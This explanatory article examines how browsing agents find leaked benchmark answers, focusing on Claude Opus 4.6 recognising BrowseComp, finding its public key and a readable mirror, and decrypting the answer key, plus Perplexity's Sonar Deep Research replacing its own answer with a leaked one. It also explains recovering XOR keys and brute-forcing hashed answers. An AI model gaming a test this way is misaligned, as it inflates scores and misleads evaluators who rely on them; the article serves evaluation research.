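# Public Answer Keys and Browsing Agents: What the Claude Opus 4.6 BrowseComp Case Shows

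## How the answers to a web-research test come to be on the web

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. They score each system's results against the answer key, which lists the correct answers. Many benchmarks are public, including their answer keys, and for years the main danger was that a language model would learn the answers during training. Browsing agents, which are language models that search the web and open pages over many steps to finish a task, can also find the key during the test. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed one such case in March 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported how Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark it was taking, BrowseComp, and decrypted the published answers.

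### How a browsing agent takes a test

In the simplest kind of test, a model answers a question, and a grader (a piece of code, another language model or a person) compares the answer with the key. Testing an agent requires more software. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets the model use tools. "Harness" alone usually covers both and means the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, limits and instructions. The transcript of a run records the model's reasoning, its searches, the pages it opened, any code it ran and its answer.

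Both an agent's score and its exposure to leaked answers depend on the harness as well as the model. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search agents from several companies. Perplexity's agents sometimes retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share models and datasets. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never did, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

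Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write an agent's run as a history:

H = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τ_T, a_T)}

The question is q. Each τ is a stretch of reasoning, each a is an action, and each o is the resulting observation. The last action, a_T, is the answer. Web research has two basic actions. The agent can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of addresses with a short snippet for each, or it can visit one of those addresses and read the page. It then reasons about the result and decides whether to search again, open another page or answer. The agent trained and tested in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) sees the first ten Google results for each query and may take up to 500 turns on one attempt at a question.

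The agent bases each decision on the history so far, or in long runs on a summary of it, so a leaked answer keeps influencing the run after the agent moves to another page. The agent can see the answer without opening the page, because search snippets also count as observations. Pang and colleagues found a run in which the result list displayed a dataset record containing the answer.

### BrowseComp

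OpenAI's BrowseComp (short for "Browsing Competition", according to *TrajLong* (2026)) contains 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) reports that each question writer started with the answer, a person, place or thing, then chose a set of properties that nothing else shared in full, and asked what had them all.

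An invented question of this type might be "Which lighthouse keeper wrote a guide to mosses, had a sister who played chess for her country, and gave their name to a harbour ferry?" The answer is Ilse Varnholt, who is also invented. Someone who already has the name can check the three facts in a few minutes, but finding it from the question alone is much harder, because there are many lighthouse keepers and no obvious page to start from.

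For each question, the writers checked that another person could not answer it within ten minutes and that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent also failed. Most systems scored under 10 per cent when the benchmark came out, and the best reached about half. Allabadi and colleagues then ran three other systems on a sample of 60 questions, and all three scored zero. Newer systems have largely overcome this difficulty. In October 2026 Pang and colleagues listed a score of 83.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. Developers still use the benchmark to compare agents, and *TrajLong*, from the same month, includes it among its twelve agent tests.

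Grading is simple because the answers are short. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, a later benchmark built from the same questions, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare each final answer with the correct one. They also point out that the original dataset holds only questions and answers, without the web pages that support them. Because this kind of grader checks only the final answer, it gives "Varnholt" the same mark whether the agent pieced the name together from old newspapers or copied it from a leaked file. Finding out which happened requires reading the transcript.

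OpenAI could have kept the answers private, but publishing a benchmark lets anyone rerun the test and compare results. Wang and colleagues count transparency, reproducibility and cumulative progress among the benefits. Researchers have made plenty of use of BrowseComp. Allabadi and colleagues cut it down to 120 questions so that university laboratories could afford to run it, and Chen and colleagues needed its questions and answers to build their own benchmark.

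Keeping the answers private also has drawbacks. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) looks at leaderboards that hide the answers and mark submissions themselves. These are expensive to maintain and tend to close after a time. In a sample of five, the paper found that model developers were skipping submission and reporting results on the public practice questions instead. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a grammar and translation benchmark with a private test set, acknowledges that keeping the set private makes results harder to reproduce.

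### Where the answers end up

The answers first appear in the test's original repository, the project's own page on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. OpenAI encrypted its BrowseComp file but left the key in public code. The data then spreads to mirrors, which are copies hosted by other people, because anyone with legitimate access to a dataset can upload it again. Han and colleagues found third-party copies of several benchmarks on Hugging Face with the correct answers attached. Pang and colleagues saw agents open a copy of BrowseComp there with the answers in plain text, in fields labelled as the reference answer. Questions also appear in other benchmarks. One agent in the same study guessed that its question belonged to a different, smaller test, and found the question and answer together in that test's raw data file.

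Answers also appear in research papers, because authors like to show examples. Pang and colleagues describe agents that took the correct answer from case studies in papers about evaluating agents. In one case, the agent also found an account of how an earlier system had reached the answer on its second try. Jacovi and colleagues had asked researchers in 2023 to keep such material out of papers, at least in plain text. Practice still varies, even among people who study leaks. Han and colleagues blacked out the reasoning and the answer in their main example, while the appendix to *Glasseek* prints several answers in full.

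Answers also reach the web through ordinary discussion. Han and colleagues mention personal blogs, which are hard to detect. Wang and colleagues add forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites, which matter most for medical tests because many of their questions come from real examinations. Public bug reports can also reveal answers. Someone posted a correction to one of BrowseComp's answers on the project's issue page, where an agent working on that question later read it.

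Records of earlier test runs are the most awkward case, because publishing them lets others check the results but also puts answers on the web. The transcripts contain the question, the agent's answer and sometimes a note on whether the grader accepted it. Pang and colleagues found agents reading both an archive of old evaluation logs and a file with another agent's complete search. Such a file can reveal more than the answer key does, since it may also include the queries and evidence that led to the answer. Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open-source agents release complete transcripts so that outsiders can look for leaks, but they also observe that released search logs spread benchmark data beyond its original source.

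### One question, two kinds of contamination

Suppose that a blogger who enjoys puzzles posts the lighthouse question together with its answer. The post can spoil the test in two ways.

In the first, a company collects text from the web to train a language model, and the text includes the blog post. Months later, a tester asks the model the question without giving it web access, and the model answers with the name Ilse Varnholt. This is training contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions or answers. The transcript shows a correct answer but no source for it. Changing the harness does not help, because the answer is now in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *M-GATE* says that this kind of contamination "cannot be undone", although testers can sometimes detect it.

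In the second case, the company finished training its model before the blogger wrote the post, so the training data did not include the question. During the test the agent searches for "lighthouse keeper", "mosses" and "chess", and the fourth result is the blog post. It opens the page, reads the question and answer, and replies "Ilse Varnholt". Han and colleagues introduced the term "search-time contamination" for cases like this, in which the retrieved material gives clues to the answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". A local newspaper's obituary of Varnholt would also reveal the answer, but it would not be derived from the test, and finding it is the skill being tested. Search-time contamination can be traced because the transcript records the page's address, and a tester can then block the page and run the question again.

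The first kind still occurs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if it appeared in full with its reference answer and had not been in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, leaked 96 per cent of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, in one case reproducing a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9 per cent. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the Baidu model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first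 place among the four to last.

BrowseComp was not one of those 20 benchmarks, and the evidence on how far it has entered training data is harder to interpret. Pang and colleagues put its questions to several models with no access to the web or to local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28 per cent of them, against an average of 1.5 per cent for a group of much smaller open models. It may have memorised some of those answers from leaks. But BrowseComp asks about real people and things, and a large model that has read a great deal about them may recognise one from the description. Pang and colleagues interpret the result mainly as a sign of how much such models now know. Either way, an agent that can guess the answer before it searches needs the web only to confirm the guess, which is much easier than the task the benchmark sets.

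Each kind also contributes to the other. A crawler, the program that collects web text for training, can later gather a page that an agent can find today.

### What canary strings and gating were for

One early defence against models training on a benchmark is the canary string, a unique run of characters that benchmark authors place in every file. Developers can then search their training text for the string and drop any document that contains it. If a finished model can recite the string, its developers evidently failed to remove every such document. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good benchmark design, recommends it.

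The string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the data leave it in, and neither is certain. The LessWrong post reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce BIG-bench's string, and that Google filters out benchmark material by other methods. Reciting the string does not prove that a model learned any answers, since the string also appears in blog posts about testing. Han and colleagues found some copies on Hugging Face from which the uploader had removed the string.

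Gating means requiring a login or an agreement before anyone can download a dataset. On Hugging Face, an owner can make people request access and then accept or refuse them, and Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* lets an organisation do this for a whole collection at once. Jacovi and colleagues suggested gating in 2023 as a way to keep crawlers out, but their main proposal was to encrypt the test data and publish the key alongside it. They assumed that developers were sincere and did not want test data in their training sets, so the encryption only had to stop automatic crawlers, which gather billions of pages without decrypting them.

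These protections were not designed to stop an agent from looking up the answer to a particular question during the test. A search engine can still list a page that contains a canary string, and nothing in an ordinary harness makes an agent stop reading when it finds one. Gating blocks an agent that has no account, but only at the original address. Two of the benchmarks that Han and colleagues studied were already gated on Hugging Face, and their agents got the answers from ungated copies.

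Testers can simply disconnect a model from the internet to keep it from looking up the answers to a programming or mathematics test. They can't do this with BrowseComp, because it tests web research. As Allabadi and colleagues put it, the questions for such a benchmark must be very hard, yet their solutions must be somewhere on the internet, or no agent could solve them. An agent with internet access can find the obituary, the chess records and the blog post. Only the blog post repeats the question word for word, so it has a good chance of appearing near the top of the search results.

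## What happened when Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and results, appeared in February with two main BrowseComp scores. A single agent had answered just under 84 per cent of the questions correctly, and a team of agents just under 87 per cent. On 6 March Anthropic lowered both scores by about a quarter of a percentage point because improved cheating detection had found answers that the agents reached in unintended ways. In two of the team's runs, the agents had decrypted the answer key. The account of the runs comes from press coverage, and the scores come from Anthropic's system cards.

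### The set-up

Anthropic calls the team set-up "multi-agent". An orchestrator coordinates the work, but it cannot search the web, open pages or run code. It can only start other agents, called subagents, and give each one part of the task. The subagents do the research, and they can search the web, fetch pages, run code and use a command line.

For the invented lighthouse question, an orchestrator might ask one subagent to look for old guides to mosses, another to go through the members of national chess teams, and another to list harbour ferries named after people. It would then compare their reports and send out the next batch of assignments. Because the orchestrator cannot look anything up itself, it must assign a subagent to investigate any new idea it has about a question, including the idea that the question comes from a test.

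Anthropic limits these runs by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes (an English word averages a little more than one). Each subagent has a context window of 200,000 tokens, the most text it can process at once. The orchestrator can use a million tokens in total. Whenever its history reaches 50,000 tokens, the harness has the model replace that history with a summary, which is called compaction.

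In the single-agent set-up, one agent has the search, fetch and code tools. It compacts its history at 50,000 tokens and must submit an answer before it has used more than 10 million. The agent is told about this limit. It stops well before the limit on most questions, but the extra tokens substantially improve its score on very hard ones.

Anthropic reports that it obtained its BrowseComp scores with the model's separate thinking mode off, because Opus 4.6 did better that way. The "reasoning" that press accounts quote is therefore probably text the model wrote between actions.

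### From a failed search to the answer key

The Decoder describes a run in which the agents used about 30 million tokens while looking for the answer in the ordinary way, searching dozens of platforms in twelve languages. The orchestrator had an allowance of only a million tokens, so the subagents must have done nearly all the reading. At 200,000 tokens each, the other 29 million would fill the context windows of 145 subagents. There may have been fewer, since an agent rereads its history at every step and the total may count the same text more than once.

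After hundreds of failed searches, the model wrote that it would try "a completely new approach". It guessed that the question came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. From then on, it analyzed the question itself while searching for the answer. According to Anthropic, the question's "extremely specific nature" led the model to suspect that someone had contrived it, perhaps for an exam or a benchmark.

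The suspicion was reasonable, because BrowseComp's questions are built backwards from an answer and do not sound like questions from people who want to know something. Someone who knew about a lighthouse keeper's moss guide, the sister's chess career and the ferry would almost certainly know the keeper's name too.

The model also considered that the question might have no answer and be a test of whether an AI would admit failure, but it kept going and worked through a list of known benchmarks. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 questions from its validation set, which its makers released publicly for developers to practise on.

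Eventually the orchestrator sent out subagents to search for BrowseComp and how to decrypt it. The project's public code contained the method, a simple cipher called XOR, and the key. The model wrote a decryption program, but the encrypted file was in a format that its web tool could not process. It found another copy on Hugging Face and downloaded it. The answers in this copy were still encrypted, unlike those in the plain-text copy that Pang and colleagues saw agents open, but the model could read the file. It used its program to decrypt the answers to all 1,266 questions, although it needed only one.

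Anthropic describes this as the first documented case of a model that started without knowing which benchmark it was taking, worked backwards to identify it, and then solved it. "Without knowing" here probably means only that the model's instructions didn't name the test. Opus 4.6 had clearly learned about benchmarks in training, since it named GAIA unprompted. It may also have read about BrowseComp, which appeared in April 2025, because Anthropic trained it on public web text from up to May 2025.

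Later retellings have made the case sound more general than it was. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of benchmarking agents, uses it to argue that breaking a test environment may be easier than solving the task. The paper says that agents began to recognise they were being tested after processing about 30 million tokens. But The Decoder gives that figure for only one run, so it is not a general threshold for suspicion. The order of events suggests that repeated failure mattered more than the number of tokens processed.

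In one of the two successful runs, the model checked the decrypted answer with a normal web search before submitting it. In the other, it submitted the answer without checking it. The check gave some protection against mistakes in the answer key, and the public correction to one of BrowseComp's answers shows that the key does contain some. But the run was still not a success at web research, because the agent had not found the name by searching. The check could also mislead a reviewer who read only the end of the transcript and saw the agent gathering evidence for a correct answer.

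### The failed attempts

Anthropic documented 16 further tasks in which Opus 4.6 tried the same strategy and failed. The Decoder mentions two kinds of obstacle. The encrypted file was sometimes in a non-text format that the agent's tools could not read, and websites sometimes required authentication, which kept the agent out.

These obstacles were not a reliable defence. The successful agents also ran into the unreadable file but got past it by finding a mirror. Logins stopped some agents only because they had not found an open copy. All the failed runs could have succeeded if they had reached the right page, and the results might change if someone uploaded another mirror or if the web tool supported more file types.

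In four cases the model stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable reply. Comparing these four unanswered questions with the two answers gained makes the strategy look somewhat worse for the score than it was, because agents that have already failed at hundreds of ordinary searches would probably have missed most of these questions anyway.

In all, 18 runs tried to find and decrypt the key, equal to 1.4 per cent of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic treats the runs' independent use of the same strategy as evidence of a reproducible pattern. This is good evidence about this model in this set-up, but much weaker evidence about other models, since all 18 runs used Opus 4.6.

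### Single agents and teams

The system card also counts unintended solutions of every kind. Anthropic's improved detection process flagged 11 of them in the multi-agent run and 3 in the single-agent run, or 0.87 and 0.24 per cent of the 1,266 questions, the two rates that The Decoder reports. The 0.87 per cent is the share of runs in which an agent obtained an answer by some unintended route. A reader could easily mistake it for the share that went after the key, because the article gives the rates straight after the 18 attempts. The 11 presumably include the two decryptions, in which case the agents reached the other nine answers without decrypting anything.

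On these figures, a team was more than three times as likely as a single agent to produce an unintended solution, but both counts are small. If each of the 14 cases had been equally likely to occur in either set-up, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3, in either direction, would still happen about 6 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly require a figure below 5 per cent before they treat a difference as more than chance.

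The two counts may not measure the same thing either. Anthropic wrote that the improved process found 3 "additional" cases in the single-agent run that the original process had missed. It reported 11 cases for the team without calling them additional. If the original process had already caught some cases in the single-agent run, the true total for that run is higher than 3 and the gap is smaller. It is unclear how many the original process caught. In the February version of the card, Anthropic described in detail a check for leaked answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but described none in the BrowseComp section.

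Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model released on 17 February, allows a partial check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model received the same kind of correction on 6 March. The improved process flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run and 9 additional ones in the single-agent run, or 0.87 and 0.71 per cent. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than 80 per cent of the time. The two models together had 22 cases in multi-agent runs and 12 in single-agent runs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 per cent of the time.

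There are still good reasons to expect more leaks from teams. Many subagents searching at once will open more pages, any of which may contain a leaked answer. A team can also keep searching for longer. The run that used 30 million tokens went to three times the single-agent limit. The difference, if it is real, could therefore come from the amount of searching and have little to do with how the agents divide the work. Anthropic's figures cannot separate the two explanations because the set-ups had different token limits. Giving a single agent the same total token limit as a team would help to settle the question.

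### The corrected scores

In the multi-agent runs, Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist, the list of addresses that the agents' tools are blocked from opening, and reran the questions whose answers had been flagged. In the single-agent runs, it marked the flagged answers wrong. The table gives the scores from both system cards. The numbers of correct answers in brackets were calculated from the percentages, since each of the 1,266 questions is worth about 0.08 of a percentage point.

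| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Correct answers lost | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% (1,063) | 83.73% (1,060) | 3 | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% (1,099) | 86.57% (1,096) | 3 | 11 | Reran them; 8 stayed correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% (946) | 74.01% (937) | 9 | 9 | Marked all 9 wrong |
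| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% (1,046) | 82.07% (1,039) | 7 | 11 | Reran them; 5 stayed correct |

In the rerun, Opus 4.6 lost 3 of its 11 flagged multi-agent answers and 3 of its flagged single-agent answers, and each score fell by three questions, as expected. Sonnet 4.6's single-agent score fell by nine questions, matching its 9 flagged answers. Its multi-agent score should have fallen by six questions if 5 of 11 flagged answers stayed correct, but the published percentages imply a drop of seven. Anthropic does not explain the extra question, which may be a slip in the changelog or a small correction made at the same time. It changes the score by only 0.08 percentage points, which makes no practical difference.

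How the flagged answers are scored matters more. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the Opus team's flagged answers wrong, the team would have had 1,088 correct answers, or about 85.9 per cent, a drop of 0.87 points instead of the published 0.24. Under the same rule, the Sonnet team would have had 1,035 correct answers, or about 81.8 per cent.

The Opus team answered 8 of its 11 questions correctly in reruns without the leaks, so marking a leaked answer wrong often penalizes an agent that could have succeeded without the leak. A rerun gives a better estimate of what the agent can do, provided that the new blocklist covers every copy of the answer. Marking the answer wrong takes less work and gives a safe lower limit. Either method is defensible, but Anthropic used reruns for teams and marked answers wrong for single agents, which affects the comparison between them.

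Opus 4.6's team led its single agent by 36 questions, or 2.8 points, both before and after the corrections. If every flagged answer is marked wrong in both set-ups, the lead shrinks to 28 questions, or 2.2 points. Sonnet 4.6's team had more flagged answers than its single agent, yet its lead grew after the corrections, from 7.9 points to 8.1. Marking every flagged answer wrong in both set-ups would have reduced that lead to 7.7 points. The teams stay ahead under all three scoring methods, but part of the published lead comes from giving only the teams a second attempt.

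The reruns also offer some evidence that agents come across leaked answers more often on harder questions. If the flagged questions had been of ordinary difficulty, each team should have answered about 9 of its 11 correctly without the leaks. Opus 4.6 answered 8, which is close, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 5, which would be unlikely if its flagged questions were typical. Eleven questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the long Opus run, in which the model turned to the benchmark only after ordinary searching had failed. An agent that cannot find an answer quickly does more searches and opens more pages, so it has more chances to come across a leak.

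None of the corrections changed the scores by much. The largest published correction was 0.71 percentage points, for Sonnet 4.6 working alone. Even without any leaks, a score of about 87 per cent on 1,266 questions has a standard error of roughly one point, so another set of equally hard questions could easily move it by that much. The token limit had a far greater effect on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that, working alone, it scored 64.69 per cent with a limit of one million tokens, 69.67 per cent with three million and 74.01 per cent with ten million. Only the last score is corrected, because Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration of each model.

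## Why the encryption did not keep the answers secret

Opus 4.6 could read BrowseComp's answers because OpenAI had published the encrypted file, the decryption method and the password. The cipher was XOR, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How XOR works

A computer stores each letter as a number made of eight bits, each a 0 or a 1. XOR, short for "exclusive or", compares two of these numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. To encrypt a word, a program applies XOR to each letter of the word and the letter in the same position in the key. Suppose the answer to an invented question is OSLO and the key is KEYS.

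| Answer | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O = 79 (01001111) | K = 75 (01001011) | 4 (00000100) |
| S = 83 (01010011) | E = 69 (01000101) | 22 (00010110) |
| L = 76 (01001100) | Y = 89 (01011001) | 21 (00010101) |
| O = 79 (01001111) | S = 83 (01010011) | 28 (00011100) |

The encrypted answer is 4, 22, 21, 28. Each 1 in the key flips one bit of the answer, so applying the key a second time flips those bits back and restores the original. For example, 4 XOR 75 is 79, the code for the letter O.

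If the text is longer than the key, the program repeats the key. BrowseComp's key is 32 bytes long, according to *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. OpenAI's code makes the key by running a password through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 32 random-looking bytes.

### Why secrecy depends on the key

Someone who knows the method and has the four numbers cannot recover the answer without the key. The key KEYS turns the numbers into OSLO, but the key VYXY turns them into ROME, and there is a key for every other four-letter word. If the key was random and used only once, someone who has only the numbers has no reason to prefer one word to another.

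The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern cryptographers follow the same rule, so publishing the method is normal, but publishing the key defeats the encryption. The US standards agency NIST compares a key to the combination of a safe and notes that even the strongest safe gives no protection against an adversary who knows the combination.

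BrowseComp's password was in its public code. According to flyingpenguin, it was also in the data file, in a column next to the encrypted question and answer. Whether or not that is right, an agent that can open both files can find the password. A better cipher would not have helped, since the model would still have used the published password to decrypt the answers.

Withholding the password would not have been enough either, because anyone who has both the original and the encrypted text can XOR the two to recover the key. This is a well-known weakness of XOR with a repeated key. In the example, 79 XOR 4 gives 75, the K of KEYS. An agent taking BrowseComp already has its question in plain text, and each row of the file uses one password for both the question and the answer. The agent could XOR the first 32 characters of the question with their encrypted version to recover the key, then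 decrypt the answer. It would first have to find its own row, but a program could try all 1,266 almost instantly.

### What the encryption was for

OpenAI's scheme resembles the one Jacovi and colleagues recommended. They thought a password-protected zip file would be enough, but warned against ordinary compression because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. They also recommended a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, including decrypted ones. *BetterBench* accepts an encrypted file with a published key as an alternative to a canary string.

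Jacovi and colleagues call their method encryption "with a public key", but the key they publish decrypts the data. The name can be misleading because in standard public-key encryption, the public key only encrypts data, and decrypting it takes a second key that the owner keeps private.

Encryption is useful even when the key is published. A search for the wording of a question will not match the encrypted file. A crawler that collects the file for training gets only meaningless characters. A researcher who opens it to check the format does not read the answers by accident. Plain-text copies have none of these protections, which is how an answer could appear in the search results that Pang and colleagues describe.

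All of these benefits depend on assumptions about the reader that are reasonable for a crawler but not for a browsing agent.

| Assumption about the reader | Why it holds for a crawler | Why it fails for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does not identify the test | It collects pages without trying to answer a question | The model knows of many benchmarks and can check its guesses with a search tool |
| Does not read the code | It stores code as ordinary text | A fetch tool opens the code, and the model can understand it |
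| Does not run code | It has no reason to decrypt a file | A code tool runs the decryption program |

Opus 4.6's subagents had all three tools. An evaluator could remove the code tool, since a model would struggle to compute SHA-256 reliably by writing out the steps. But agents also use code for legitimate research, such as sorting a long table, and removing the tool would not protect answers already available in plain text.

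Encryption can fail to keep the answers secret even when developers are sincere, as Jacovi and colleagues assumed they would be. A developer can want clean results, as Anthropic apparently did, and still run an agent that decrypts the answer key.

### Did the model crack the encryption?

The Decoder's headline said that Opus 4.6 "cracked the encryption", but the article explains that the model used a published password. flyingpenguin objected that the model had copied a five-line function and applied it to data with the key in the next column, and that OpenAI's scheme should be called "obfuscation", which makes data harder to read without making it secret.

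The objection to "cracked" is correct, because the word suggests that the model defeated the cipher. "Decrypted" is accurate, because it ordinarily means turning encrypted text back into readable text with a key. "Obfuscation" also fairly describes the published file. flyingpenguin is less fair in treating the published key as an obvious design mistake. Encrypting the answers with a published key was a reasonable defense against crawlers, and researchers had recommended it. It became inadequate once agents could read and run the code.

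Cracking a cipher means recovering the protected information without being given the key. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this with real cryptographic schemes, most of which were once candidates for US government standards. The model gets a scheme's source code, while a separate program holds the secrets and answers only certain requests. The model must write an attack that still works when the testers rerun it with new random values.

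Each of the five models broke 32 to 42 of the 49 schemes with a known practical attack. Of the 142 schemes without one, each model broke 6 to 12 at full strength. Two models independently found a previously unreported way to recover the full key of a scheme called SpoC. Some models can therefore crack real ciphers, but the BrowseComp runs are not evidence of that ability because Opus 4.6 had the key.

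The decryption was easy for a model that can program. The harder steps were recognizing from the question alone that it came from a test, identifying the test, and finding a copy of the file that the model's tools could read. Even flyingpenguin calls the discovery of that copy "genuinely interesting".

### Keeping the key private

A maintainer could use a strong cipher and keep the key private. AES, a widely used standard cipher, usually has ten rounds of scrambling. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list on a weakened version with seven rounds takes about 2⁹⁹ steps, or about 20 billion years on a computer performing a trillion steps a second. An agent would therefore have a much better chance of finding a leaked key than of breaking the cipher.

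That makes protecting the key the main difficulty. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that encryption fails if the private key is exposed. Anyone who receives the key to score a model might leak it. Changing the key after a leak protects only new copies, because the old key still opens every file already downloaded.

The maintainer can keep the key private by doing all the scoring, but then outsiders cannot check the results. The survey also describes TRUCE, a 2024 system that uses specialised cryptography and protected computing to run a private test on a private model without revealing either one. Such methods require more computing power.

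### Publishing hashes instead of answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a way for anyone to check answers without a secret key. The maintainer publishes a hash of each answer, which is a fixed-length value computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but there is no known practical way to recover the text from the hash. To mark a submitted answer, an evaluator hashes it and compares the result with the published hash.

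Bricman designed the method for tests on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where a public answer key could do harm. Experts submit questions with hashed answers and then try to answer one another's questions. An auditor compares the hashes without seeing the answers and keeps the questions on which enough experts agree.

Hashes require an exact match, since changing even one letter gives a completely different value. Pang and colleagues mention a public correction to a BrowseComp answer that added a missing letter to a surname. With a hashed key, every agent that spelled the name correctly would have been marked wrong, and nobody could have seen why by looking at the key. A language model acting as grader can overlook a missing letter.

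Guessing is a more serious problem. Suppose the answer is a year between 1900 and 2026. An agent with a code tool can hash all 127 possibilities and see which one matches, which takes a fraction of a second with an ordinary fast hash. In 2012, Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, made the same argument about Social Security numbers. There are about a billion possible numbers, and Felten noted that a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. In 2024, the FTC repeated the warning that hashing does not make personal data anonymous, using phone numbers as an example.

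Bricman recommends deliberately slow hash functions, and gives settings that allow about one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying all 127 possible years would then take just over two hours. But honest evaluators would face the same delay, and marking one answer to each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions would take them about 21 hours on the same core. If the hash were slow enough for the 127 guesses to take a year, marking the whole test once would take about ten years. Guessing the year takes at most 127 times as much work as marking one answer, however slow the hash is.

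Bricman also hashes the question along with the answer. Extra text added this way is called a salt. It prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashed years and using it for every question, but the attacker can still try all 127 years on one question. Felten initially suggested keeping the salt secret. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected in the comments that salts are public by design, and Felten agreed that the method needed a protected secret. Such a secret would prevent outsiders from testing their guesses, but the maintainer would again have a key to guard.

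Names are harder to guess than years, but research can narrow the possibilities. An agent working on the lighthouse question might find a register of 3,000 keepers. At one hash a minute, it could test every name in 50 hours on one core, or in about three hours on 16. Bricman recognises that a language model could speed this up by trying the most likely answers first, and says the aim is to make guessing computationally demanding and unattractive, since no hash can make it impossible. That may be enough for obscure technical answers, but it suits BrowseComp poorly because the agent could use a published hash to confirm the right keeper without checking the moss guide, the chess career or the ferry.

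### Why one mirror is enough

flyingpenguin argues that OpenAI's encryption failed while "real access controls" worked, because logins and file formats stopped some of Opus 4.6's attempts. But the file format was only a limitation of the model's web tool, and a login protects only the copy behind it.

Jacovi and colleagues noted this weakness of gating in 2023, and Han and colleagues point out that someone with legitimate access can post an open copy by accident. If 500 people have access to a gated dataset and each has a 1 per cent chance of posting an open copy, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent.

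An agent needs only one open copy, so the maintainer has to find and remove them all. Han and colleagues asked for several unofficial copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or gated, which may help until someone uploads another. The problem also tends to grow with time. Wang and colleagues found stronger signs of contamination in older medical tests, probably because people had more time to copy and discuss them.

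Mirroring an encrypted file is harmless if the cipher is strong and the maintainer has kept the key private, because the copy is as unreadable as the original. BrowseComp's password is published, so anyone who has it can decrypt a copy. According to flyingpenguin, the password is also the file's canary string, which people are supposed to leave in place when they copy a benchmark, so anyone who does this passes on the key with the data.

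## Answers found by ordinary searching, and their effect on scores

An agent that finds an open copy of a test through an ordinary search can get a leaked answer with far less effort than Opus 4.6 spent decrypting one. In mid-2025, Han and colleagues were the first to measure how often this happens. Wang and colleagues followed in June 2026 with a study of medical tests that also tracks what an agent does after it finds the answer.

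### The first measurement

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its interface lets a tester block particular sites, search only chosen ones, or exclude pages published after a given date.

The agents took three tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual ones. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and each agent answered them four times to reduce the effect of chance. None of these tests was designed to measure web research, but developers were already using Humanity's Last Exam to show how well their research agents performed.

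The researchers counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the name of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rate was about 3.4 per cent for all three agents. On SimpleQA it was between 1.0 and 1.2 per cent, and on GPQA it ranged from 1.9 per cent for Sonar Reasoning Pro to 4.2 per cent for Sonar Deep Research. This method misses every copy on other sites and can count pages that never showed the agent the answer.

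Some agents clearly used the answers they found. In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, compared it with the answer in a third party's copy of the dataset, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

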